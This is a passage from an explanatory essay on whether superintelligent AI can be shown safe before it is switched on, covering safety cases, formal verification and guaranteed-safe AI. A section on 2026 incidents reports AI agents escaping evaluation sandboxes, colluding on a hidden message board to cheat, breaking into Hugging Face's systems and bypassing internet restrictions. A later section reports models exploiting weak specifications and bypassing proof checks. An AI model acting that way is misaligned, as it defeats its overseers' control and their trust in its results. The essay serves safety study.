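# Whether a superintelligent system can be shown to be safe before it is switched on, and the comparison with predicting an embryo

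## What is being asked, and what counts as switching a system on

One of the older disputes in AI safety is whether people who build a machine much cleverer than themselves could show that it is safe before they let it run. Some researchers have hoped for a mathematical proof. Others think that tests and careful argument could give enough confidence. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis denied that anyone could have such confidence.

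A superintelligent system is an artificial system far more capable than the best humans, including its designers, at nearly all intellectual tasks. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The timing of a safety check matters because, if a system can improve itself and resist correction, people who discover a mistake after switching it on may be unable to fix it or to repeat the first real test.

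Predicting a superintelligent system's conduct from its code can be compared to predicting an animal from a fertilised egg. The egg is tiny and biologists can read its DNA, but the animal that grows from it is enormously complicated. If even a complete description of the egg lets biologists predict little about the animal, a superintelligent system's conduct may be similarly hard to predict from its code. How serious this problem is depends on what we want to predict about the system.

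### Where the demand comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made the best-known early version of the demand. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) ruled out any safety measure that works only because the system has limited intelligence or false beliefs, on the grounds that such measures fail in the long run. It also sketched an ideal of software that its designers know to be perfectly reliable, for reasons they could explain to a non-programmer, and an AI that "creates zero risk". He offered both as exercises in imagining perfection before anyone had to make trade-offs, so they were closer to wishes than conditions. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how he later arrived at a condition. In late 2002 he looked back at AI proposals he had made in 1997, when he had argued carefully for pressing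 ahead at full speed. He had allowed for a fundamental mistake and judged the risk worth taking. He now concluded that the risk would have killed him, and that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Readers objected at once. One commented that someone who tries to solve safety without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and will also finish after the people who skipped the problem. Another answered that finishing first is worth nothing unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build such systems, later criticised the demand for proof as well. "Know positively" could mean several different things, so it helps to ask what it would require before taking sides.

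### Safety and advance assurance

The claim that a system is safe can't be proved or tested until someone states three things: the specification, which is exactly what the system must or must not do; the setting in which it will operate; and the level of risk that people will tolerate. A footbridge, for example, can be safe for walkers but not for lorries.

The literature on safety cases already includes the last two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the aim as showing that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as equivalent to posing no unacceptable risk. Both definitions leave the specification to someone else. That is fine for a bridge,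 since everyone agrees that it should stay up, but specifying what a superintelligent system should do may be the hardest part of the job. Yudkowsky remarked in 2001 that if you ask twenty futurists to define perfectly friendly behaviour, you get twenty answers. He also gave the example of an AI that is asked to solve a famous mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment to do it, killing everyone. Any human can see that this is the wrong result, but a one-paragraph definition of friendliness may well permit it.

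Advance assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe, reached before the system can act in ways that cannot be undone. A team that launches on a hunch does not have assurance, even if the system turns out to be safe. The deadline for reaching assurance depends on when the system becomes able to do lasting damage, not on the company's schedule.

### Four standards of assurance

How much confidence is enough? People in this dispute have at least four standards in mind, and they do not always say which.

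The most demanding standard is certainty that no harm will happen in the real world. Yudkowsky's "zero risk" ideal is an example. No bridge meets this standard, because its steel may contain a flaw that inspectors missed, and a future earthquake may be bigger than any on record.

Proof relative to assumptions is a different thing. Here a mathematician shows that if a list of assumptions A holds, then the system never violates its specification. The list has to include a description of the system and, if the specification concerns effects outside the computer, a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts. The theorem can be as certain as anything in arithmetic. What it buys in the real world is an inequality. If harm means a violation of the specification, harm can occur only where A fails, so

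P(harm) ≤ P(A is false),

and no amount of further mathematics will shrink the right-hand side. Somebody has to go and check the assumptions.

A bounded probability of harm means a defensible upper limit, such as one chance in a million per year. The period matters as much as the number, because a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year, which sounds tolerable to some people, comes to about 40 per cent over fifty years if the years are independent.

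When there is no theorem and no number that anyone would defend, only reasoned judgement remains. Competent people examine the evidence, argue about it, and conclude that the system is acceptably safe. Most safety cases for AI aim at this, but practice still falls short of this aim. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

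Much of the dispute over "provably safe" AI comes from people shifting between these standards. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines that are inherently stable and safe, and preferably "this safety should be mathematically provable". That could be a request for a theorem with assumptions attached, or for something stronger. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post insisted that a robust solution must tie the program's code firmly to a proof that it will not produce detrimental outcomes. But a proof about code can cover outcomes only by relying on a model of the world, which could be wrong. So when an advocate promises proof and a critic replies that nobody can prove anything about the physical world, they may both be right, because the advocate means a theorem that depends on assumptions and the critic is denying certainty.

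### Predicting a path and predicting a property

The word "predict" is also ambiguous. One meaning is trajectory prediction, which is forecasting exactly what a system will do, step by step. Nobody can do this for a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. The minute at which the heating will come on next Tuesday depends on the weather, who leaves the door open and how many guests turn up.

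Yet we can easily show that the room will stay between 19 and 21 degrees, give or take a short lag. Suppose the heater, when running, supplies more heat than the room loses on the coldest day of the year. Then whenever the temperature drops to 19, the heater starts and the room warms. Suppose also that it is always cooler than 21 degrees outside and that nothing else heats the room. Then whenever the temperature reaches 21, the heater stops and the room cools. This is property prediction, which means showing that whatever a system does will have, or lack, some stated feature. Trajectory prediction gives the temperature T(t) at each moment t, while property prediction shows only that T(t) stays inside some set, here the interval from 19 to 21, for every t. We don't have to track individual guests or doors to show this, but we do have to make assumptions about the world. If it is hotter than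 21 degrees outside on an August afternoon, the conclusion no longer follows.

Bridge engineers work in the same way. They estimate the greatest load a bridge will have to carry and the least strength it could have, and keep the strength well above the load. They are then justified in saying that the bridge will stand, even though they have not forecast every vibration or the position of every vehicle.

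Some properties can be established only by following the whole path. To show that "the heater will come on an even number of times this winter", one has to follow every click, because one extra click reverses the answer. The temperature band is easier to establish because every possible disturbance is corrected in the same way, so the details don't matter. Much of the dispute is about whether "this system never causes a catastrophe" is more like the temperature band or the even number, and the answer may differ from one design to another.

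### What "switched on" can mean

Because of how companies make modern AI systems, building one is not cleanly separated from using it, whereas a bridge is built before anyone drives across it.

Engineers first write code that defines the structure of a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic operations, and a procedure for adjusting it. The code shows very little of how the finished system will behave. That depends on the weights, billions of numbers inside the network that start out more or less random and change during training. Early in training, the procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting text. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can simply read the system's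 behaviour from them, so people find out what it does after training, by running it and watching.

In reinforcement learning, the network has to act to learn. If the task is to repair a piece of software, the network issues commands and a real computer carries them out, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the commands can access. The system is therefore running and acting long before anyone would call it finished.

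"Before it is switched on" might mean before training, before the company's own staff start to use the system, or before release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process in a similar way, into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The choice of moment affects what an assessor can examine. Before training there are no weights, only code, data and a plan, so an assessor can study the training procedure or the sandbox but not the system itself. By the time of release, the weights and months of test results provide better evidence, but the system has also had months in which to act.

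The companies' written rules have tended to place their strictest requirements at release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before deployment. Only a model at the more extreme "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases. Developers do also test models earlier. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that they typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

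### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) got past the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

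Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reported their own view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, published under the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so information on that subject comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

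According to OpenAI's account, the trouble started before the evaluations. Agents left the first message for one another on 12 May, during a training run, and one gained unintended internet access two weeks later. The evaluations ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because their purpose was to find out what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had guardrails that could have caught the activity but did not use them in the evaluations.

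These agents got out of their testing environments even though they were far from superintelligent. OpenAI reports that many already had the answer they needed, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had misjudged how the grading program worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

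OpenAI responded by tightening the earlier stages. On 18 August it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities, and disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for deployment. A similar but smaller incident occurred on 20 September, during a training run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. An agent working on a search task, with no permission to use the live internet, found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI noted that its reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, and then paused all other training, evaluation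 and tool-using operation of its most capable models.

The harm seems to have been slight. The episode is instructive because this time there was a safety case, and OpenAI could identify the premise that was false: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". This is a practical example of the inequality described earlier, since the safety argument covered the situation in which its assumptions held and the agent was in a different one.

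Eight days later OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move the safety check much earlier. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, noted that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment. By November OpenAI said that it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment, its disposition to act as its makers intend, to prevent harm during research. It relies heavily on security and sandboxing instead, and tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible test for its existing models, but for a far more capable system, the people in charge would have to extrapolate from weaker models' attempts to escape.

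## What a formal proof can establish about a program or a neural network

When a team of models fails to break out of a sandbox, the developers learn about those models and those attempts. A mathematical proof can cover every possible attempt, including ones nobody has thought of, provided that the real sandbox matches its mathematical description. Formal verification means writing such a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Programmers have used it on ordinary software with some striking results, but it has made much less progress with neural networks.

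### How a verification goes

For example, a program might count the cars in a car park with 100 spaces and operate the barrier. The model of this system consists of a number n, which starts at 0, and two events. When a car arrives, the program opens the barrier and adds 1 to n if n is less than 100, and otherwise does nothing. When a car leaves, the program subtracts 1 from n unless n is 0. The specification is that n never exceeds 100.

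Cars can arrive and leave in endlessly many orders, and testing the program covers only the orders that somebody tried. A proof instead uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "n is at most 100". It holds at the start, when n is 0. Suppose it holds just before some event. If the event is an arrival and the program adds 1, then n was less than 100, so it was at most 99, and the new value is at most 100. A departure never raises n. The property therefore holds after every event, whatever order the cars arrive and leave in.

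The property we want to prove is often too weak to serve as its own invariant. Suppose a ferry starts empty and loads and unloads cars only in pairs, and we want to show that it never carries exactly seven. "The number is not seven" fails as an invariant, because a ferry with five cars satisfies it and one more pair makes seven. The stronger statement that the number is always even works. Finding statements like this takes insight, and in real projects it can take most of the time.

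The last ingredient is a proof checker. People make mistakes in long proofs, so they write them in a formal language in which every step must follow a fixed rule, and a small program checks each step. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust the checker, but not whoever wrote the proof. Some researchers therefore hope to get useful work out of AI systems they don't trust.

The car-park theorem is about n. If a motorcyclist rides round the barrier, the theorem is still true and the count is wrong.

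### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can undo every protection elsewhere. seL4 is a small kernel written mostly in the programming language C. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its C code always does what its specification requires. They believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

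They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract states what each request to the kernel should achieve, but not how. A more detailed one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. The team proved that every step the C code can take matches a step the detailed description allows, and that every step in the detailed description matches one the abstract description allows, so the C code never does anything the abstract description rules out. As part of this work they proved more than 150 invariants, for example that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right kind. Establishing invariants took 80 per cent of the effort in linking the abstract and detailed descriptions, which was the harder half of the proof.

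The proof does not assume that the programs running on the kernel behave well. In the model, those programs may change any memory they can access, in any way. The theorem therefore covers buggy and malicious programs, including ones that nobody had written in 2009. Klein and colleagues could not predict what these programs would do, but they could show that none of them would crash the kernel, as long as the proof's assumptions held.

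Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools that later projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to other hardware had uncovered 16 defects in the code, and verification then uncovered another 144. Adding one feature changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke invariants on which much of the proof relied, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to verify a neural network that its developers keep retraining.

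In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of low-level assembly code and the code that starts the machine were all correct. On some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, which removes the need to trust the compiler there. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware must still work to specification, and any device that writes directly to memory must behave properly. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in its model, so it does not rule out leaks through timing.

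The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification, while people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the start-up code and the hardware assumptions. The project is describing its own product, but its report is what one would expect if harm can occur only where an assumption fails. Some outside evidence comes from researchers who spent six years of processor time testing C compilers. They found programs compiled into wrong code by every compiler they tested except the then-current version of CompCert, which comes with a similar proof.

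None of this shows that the specification describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows that the code has precisely the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to spot its errors.

### Bounding what a neural network can output

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, so engineers have to verify the weights together with the short program that runs the network. Verifying the program alone would tell them almost nothing about safety. A trained network follows a precise sequence of instructions, so formal methods apply to it in principle, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. But a proof needs an exact specification, and for many tasks that networks are trained to do, such as recognising cats,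 nobody can write one. If people could define exactly which grids of pixels show a cat, they would have little need for a network to find them. Researchers therefore prove narrower statements. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form as a statement that for every input x in some region, the output f(x) satisfies some condition.

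The simplest method for proving such statements is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes h = ReLU(x − 0.5) and then outputs 2h + 1.

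- x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
- ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so h lies between 0 and 0.5.
- 2h + 1 lies between 1 and 2.

This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The answer is also exact, since x = 0 gives 1 and x = 1 gives 2.

Suppose a network has two identical units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x), and outputs a − b. The output is always 0. But interval bound propagation computes a range of 0 to 1 for each unit, which gives a − b a range from −1 (if a is 0 and b is 1) to 1 (if a is 1 and b is 0). Neither case can happen, because a and b are always equal. The method uses only the two ranges and ignores the fact that both units have the same input.

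The range from −1 to 1 is loose but correct, since it contains 0. Computer scientists call a method like this sound, which means that it never certifies a false property, though it can fail to certify a true one. For example, interval bound propagation would return "unknown" if we used it to check whether this network's output stays below 0.5, even though it does.

In deep networks, the looseness of the bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect in networks that recognize handwritten digits by replacing more careful bounds with interval bounds in part of the calculation. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 units in a four-layer network and by more than 700 in a six-layer one.

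A better method carries formulas through the network instead of ranges. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, bounds each unit above and below by straight lines in x. When x is between 0 and 1, both units in the example equal x, so the bounds show that the output, x − x, is exactly 0. When x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU bends at 0 and no straight line can match it, so the best these lines can show is that the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

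Exact methods remove the bend by splitting the problem into cases. If x is 0 or more, both units equal x, and if x is negative, both equal 0, so the difference is exactly 0 in either case. However, each unit whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases, and fifty can produce more than a thousand trillion. Good verifiers use rough bounds to dismiss large groups of cases together, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any shortcut will always work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that checking robustness in ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that avoids this explosion in the worst case.

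### Which networks people can verify

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers trained a set of small networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In 2017, Reluplex, an early exact verifier, proved properties of these networks, such as a limit on one of the scores whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Each network has only 300 ReLU units, but these allow 2³⁰⁰ cases in principle, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The proofs were feasible because Reluplex did not have to examine most of those cases one by one. It also helped that the five inputs mean something to a pilot, so people could say what the networks should do.

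Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that researchers now set for their verifiers. The table below lists some of these problems.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone is stable within a certain region, with a small network standing in for its physics |
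| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets stated conditions in stated encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value shifts by at most 1/255 |
| Predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in range, or moves the right way, as sensor readings change |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one, some or all pixels change slightly |

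These are the sizes of the networks that people submitted, and a tool may fail on many of the problems for a given network. Size isn't a reliable guide to difficulty. Verifying a large network when one pixel of the image is altered may be easier than verifying a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. To make transformers feasible to verify, the people who proposed that benchmark cut them down to two or three layers, and these smaller networks labelled only about 60 per cent of undisturbed images correctly. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

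In June 2026 Vorobyov and Ilyushin reported splitting the memory load between graphics processors and completing an exact proof for a network from the competition's CIFAR-100 set of image classifiers, which have a few million parameters each. Tools that verify the actual software, including the rounding errors in its arithmetic, perform worse. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that such tools solved less than 10% of problems involving whole networks, and put their upper limit between 64 and 512 neurons.

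A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger than those vision transformers. The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only enter prompts and observe the outputs must, in the worst case, try all of them, since any prompt it skips could produce a failure. A verifier can avoid this if the permitted prompts are described by a rule, such as a simple grammar, so that one argument covers a whole family of them. That may work for a program that accepts a fixed set of commands, but it is much less promising for a system that anybody can ask anything.

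### Why a stable output is not the same as a safe one

Most image properties in the competition are forms of local robustness. The verifier takes an input x₀ that the network labels correctly and tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every input within a small distance ε of x₀. This matters because attackers can sometimes fool an image classifier with changes too small for people to notice.

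A collision-avoidance network that answered "clear of conflict" for every input would be perfectly robust, because its output would never change, but it would let two aircraft fly into each other. A robustness theorem shows only that the network treats nearby inputs alike. Someone must separately judge whether its answers are right, and the theorem does not cover inputs far from the ones the verifier started with.

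More stability is not always better, because some small changes in the input should change the output. A driving system should react to a child at the far end of a road, who may take up only a few pixels in the camera image, and a language model should respond differently when the word "not" is added to an instruction. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* notes that training a network to meet a global limit on how fast its output can change with its input reduces its accuracy, and that the regions in which the network is then certifiably stable are still tiny.

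### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods described so far don't require knowing how the network gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by working backwards from the weights to the algorithm the weights carry out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this knowledge makes proofs shorter.

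The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. They then examined the networks' internals and found a simple method. One component gives each number an importance that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so the largest number dominates. Another component copies that number to the output.

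They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right. There are only about 17 million inputs, so one valid proof is to try them all. This took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. Next they used part of their interpretation of the network to show that if it handles certain simpler inputs correctly, those containing at most three different numbers, then it must also handle mixtures of them correctly. Checking only the simpler inputs took about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Proofs that used the whole interpretation needed only about 2²¹ operations, or 2 million, but the best of these guaranteed just 70 per cent, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

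The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the researchers haven't explained. Besides the main pattern, the weights contain a small residue that looks like noise. In practice it does little harm, since the errors it causes mostly don't accumulate. But nobody has a short argument for why they don't, so a short proof must allow for the possibility that they do. In one case the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that a human could understand. If so, it will be far harder to prove guarantees about a large network with many layers than about this one, because errors can accumulate in many more places.

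The method may be more useful for grading explanations than for certifying networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the bound as a measure of how good an explanation is, because a faithful explanation of how a network works should yield a tighter bound from a shorter proof.

Accuracy also allows for errors. A typical network, with an exact accuracy of 99.92 per cent, still gets about 13,000 inputs wrong. That's fine for picking the largest of four numbers, but a safety specification for a superintelligent system would presumably require that it never do certain things, and a high average can hide a few disastrous exceptions.

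### What AI contributes to proof writing

Verifying one small kernel took twenty person-years, which helps to explain why so few programmers verify their software. AI models may greatly reduce the work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use "vericoding" to mean that a human writes a formal specification and a language model writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification.

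In one of their tasks, the model must write a function that adds two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s, and returns the sum in the same form. It must also prove that the function always returns the correct sum. If the checker rejects the answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to a total of five attempts. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, and Bursuc and colleagues ran nine models on most of them.

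| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025), one of the benchmark's creators, quotes the higher column. He also says that AI has gone from 68 to 96 per cent in a year at the easier job of proving existing programs correct. The 96 per cent again combines several models. The best single model went from 68 to 89 per cent, still a large gain. All these results come from models available in mid-2025, and the stronger models of 2026 would probably do better.

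Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that the specification was too weak in about 9 per cent of them and a poor translation of the original in another 15 per cent. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what people had meant to ask for. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models wrote one. The researchers also had to screen out answers containing commands that make the checker skip the proof. A screening program can catch those commands, but spotting a weak specification takes someone who knows what the program is for. These tasks were small, typically needing fewer than 100 lines of code, and it would be much harder to notice what is missing from a specification for a superintelligent system.

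### Extracting what a network has learned

Tegmark wants to use this technique to avoid deploying powerful neural networks. In his plan, a network learns to do something useful, then writes out what it has learned as an ordinary program, along with a proof that the program meets a human's specification. People deploy only the program. They don't need to read the proof or trust the network, because a checker of about 300 lines of Python can confirm that the proof is valid. He compares the network to an engineer who finds a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, and says we would have the engineer write the method down so we could check it, rather than send the engineer along to steer.

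Much of what a network has learned may have no compact program. Extraction is always possible in a trivial sense, because a network is already a program and its weights can be copied into a file, but a proof about that file would have to deal with the same billions of unexplained numbers. Tegmark's plan needs a program with enough structure to reason about, and nothing guarantees that one exists. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so under any code some strings have no shorter description, and by the same counting most can't be shortened by much. Trained weights are not random strings, so this argument doesn't show that they lack a compact program. Still, a good part of what a network learns could consist of countless small regularities and exceptions, such as the ways in which faces differ. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules for recognising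 objects in photographs, and networks trained on examples overtook them. The tiny transformers of Gross and colleagues had learned a very simple algorithm, and even there the leftover noise weakened the shortest proofs.

Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can extract a larger share of their own knowledge. He points out that cats can't write code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. The guess is reasonable, but so far it rests on little more than this comparison. Even a growing share may not be enough, because the amount left over can grow too. A system that can write down half of the 100 things it knows leaves out 50, while a far more capable one that can write down 90 per cent of 10,000 leaves out 1,000. People would then be under pressure to run the network itself to use the rest.

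The plan looks most promising where engineers can state exactly what counts as success. Rocket guidance and secure messaging may be two such areas, and Tegmark's group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. The plan is much less useful for advising a patient or running a company, where nobody has a formal specification to give the machine.

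## Proofs of safety in the physical world

A theorem about a messaging app can be about software alone. Much of the harm people fear from a superintelligent system would happen outside the computer, in laboratories, power grids and human bodies, so a proof about such harm needs a model of the world as well as a program. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, make the strongest case that engineers can build good enough world models and prove useful things with them.

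Both papers use the example of a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds strands of DNA. A biologist types a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for DNA's four chemical units, and the machine joins the units in that order. Researchers use the strands to develop medicines, but somebody could also use them to make a dangerous virus. A proof of safety would have to show in advance that a synthesiser taking instructions from an AI system will never help anyone make such a virus.

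### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. To prevent such an attack without relying on the AI to refuse, they want every machine involved, including the chips in the data centre, the synthesiser and the drones, to act only after receiving a proof of safety.

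Their chain has four kinds of component:

- Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification.
- Provably compliant hardware is a device that provably meets a specification, such as a chip that runs only proof-carrying code.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a proposed action against a formal rule and blocks the action if it breaks the rule.
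- A provable meta-contract controls how people can create or change contracts, for instance through a voting procedure.

An AI system would submit a sequence to the synthesiser, together with a proof that the sequence satisfies the machine's rule. A small proof checker would examine the proof, and the contract would keep the pumps locked unless the proof was valid. A meta-contract would specify who may change the rule. Even a hostile AI far cleverer than everyone in the building couldn't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

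The proof about the program assumes that the processor works to specification. The proof about the processor assumes that the factory built it to the design and that nobody has tampered with it since. Tegmark and Omohundro propose further proofs and sensors to support these assumptions, but these eventually depend on a claim about metal or chemicals that somebody has to check by measuring.

They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of a very powerful AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every world satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it.

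Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a system can't be proved safe, it has a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit. This is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely, since in principle someone could check every state, and the check would be a proof. The argument is weaker for a laboratory. If the axioms don't mention whether the building has a back door, nobody can prove that intruders can't get in, even if there is no back door. A real flaw may also be practically impossible to exploit. Nobody can prove that a thief won't open a safe with a thirty-digit code, because he might guess it on the first try, but the chance is one in 10³⁰. Tegmark and Omohundro's own scheme relies on cryptographic keys, which an attacker could also guess in principle. So their argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every other safeguard must fail.

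### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its seventeen authors. The paper defines a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee, and three parts produce that guarantee.

The world model takes the state of the surroundings and an action by the AI, and predicts what could happen next. The prediction may be a single result, a set of probabilities or a list of possibilities. The specification takes a course of events, described in the model's terms, and determines whether it is acceptable. The verifier takes the AI system, the world model and the specification. If it succeeds, it produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

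The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to describe the whole world. Where the details are uncertain, it should err toward including too many possibilities rather than too few. Interval bounds for neural networks work the same way, since they may be wider than necessary but never leave out an output the network can produce.

That policy helps with people, whom nobody can predict accurately. The synthesiser's model doesn't have to predict what customers will order, because it can allow them to order anything. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every possible order. The seL4 team handled malicious programs in the same way, and both are examples of property prediction.

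The scheme also allows the AI to remain a neural network that nobody understands, provided the verifier checks each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that writing a world model may be easier than understanding the network, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. The comparison is encouraging for areas with simple rules. But unlike the rules of chess, which people invented, the rules by which a virus harms a human body have to be discovered, and they may not be simple.

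### A guarantee for a DNA synthesiser

Suppose regulators draw up a list of one million forbidden sequences. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose these sequences and all orders have the same length. The specification is:

The machine never makes a strand whose sequence is on the list.

A machine that refuses every order satisfies this requirement, so customers will want a second one, that the machine fill legitimate orders. The calculation below concerns only the first.

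Checking orders against the list isn't enough, because the chemistry makes mistakes and a permitted order could come out as a forbidden strand. The controller therefore refuses any order that differs from a listed sequence in fewer than ten letters. The world model must contain at least the following (the numbers are invented):

- The controller's program and the processor that runs it.
- The customers, who may order anything.
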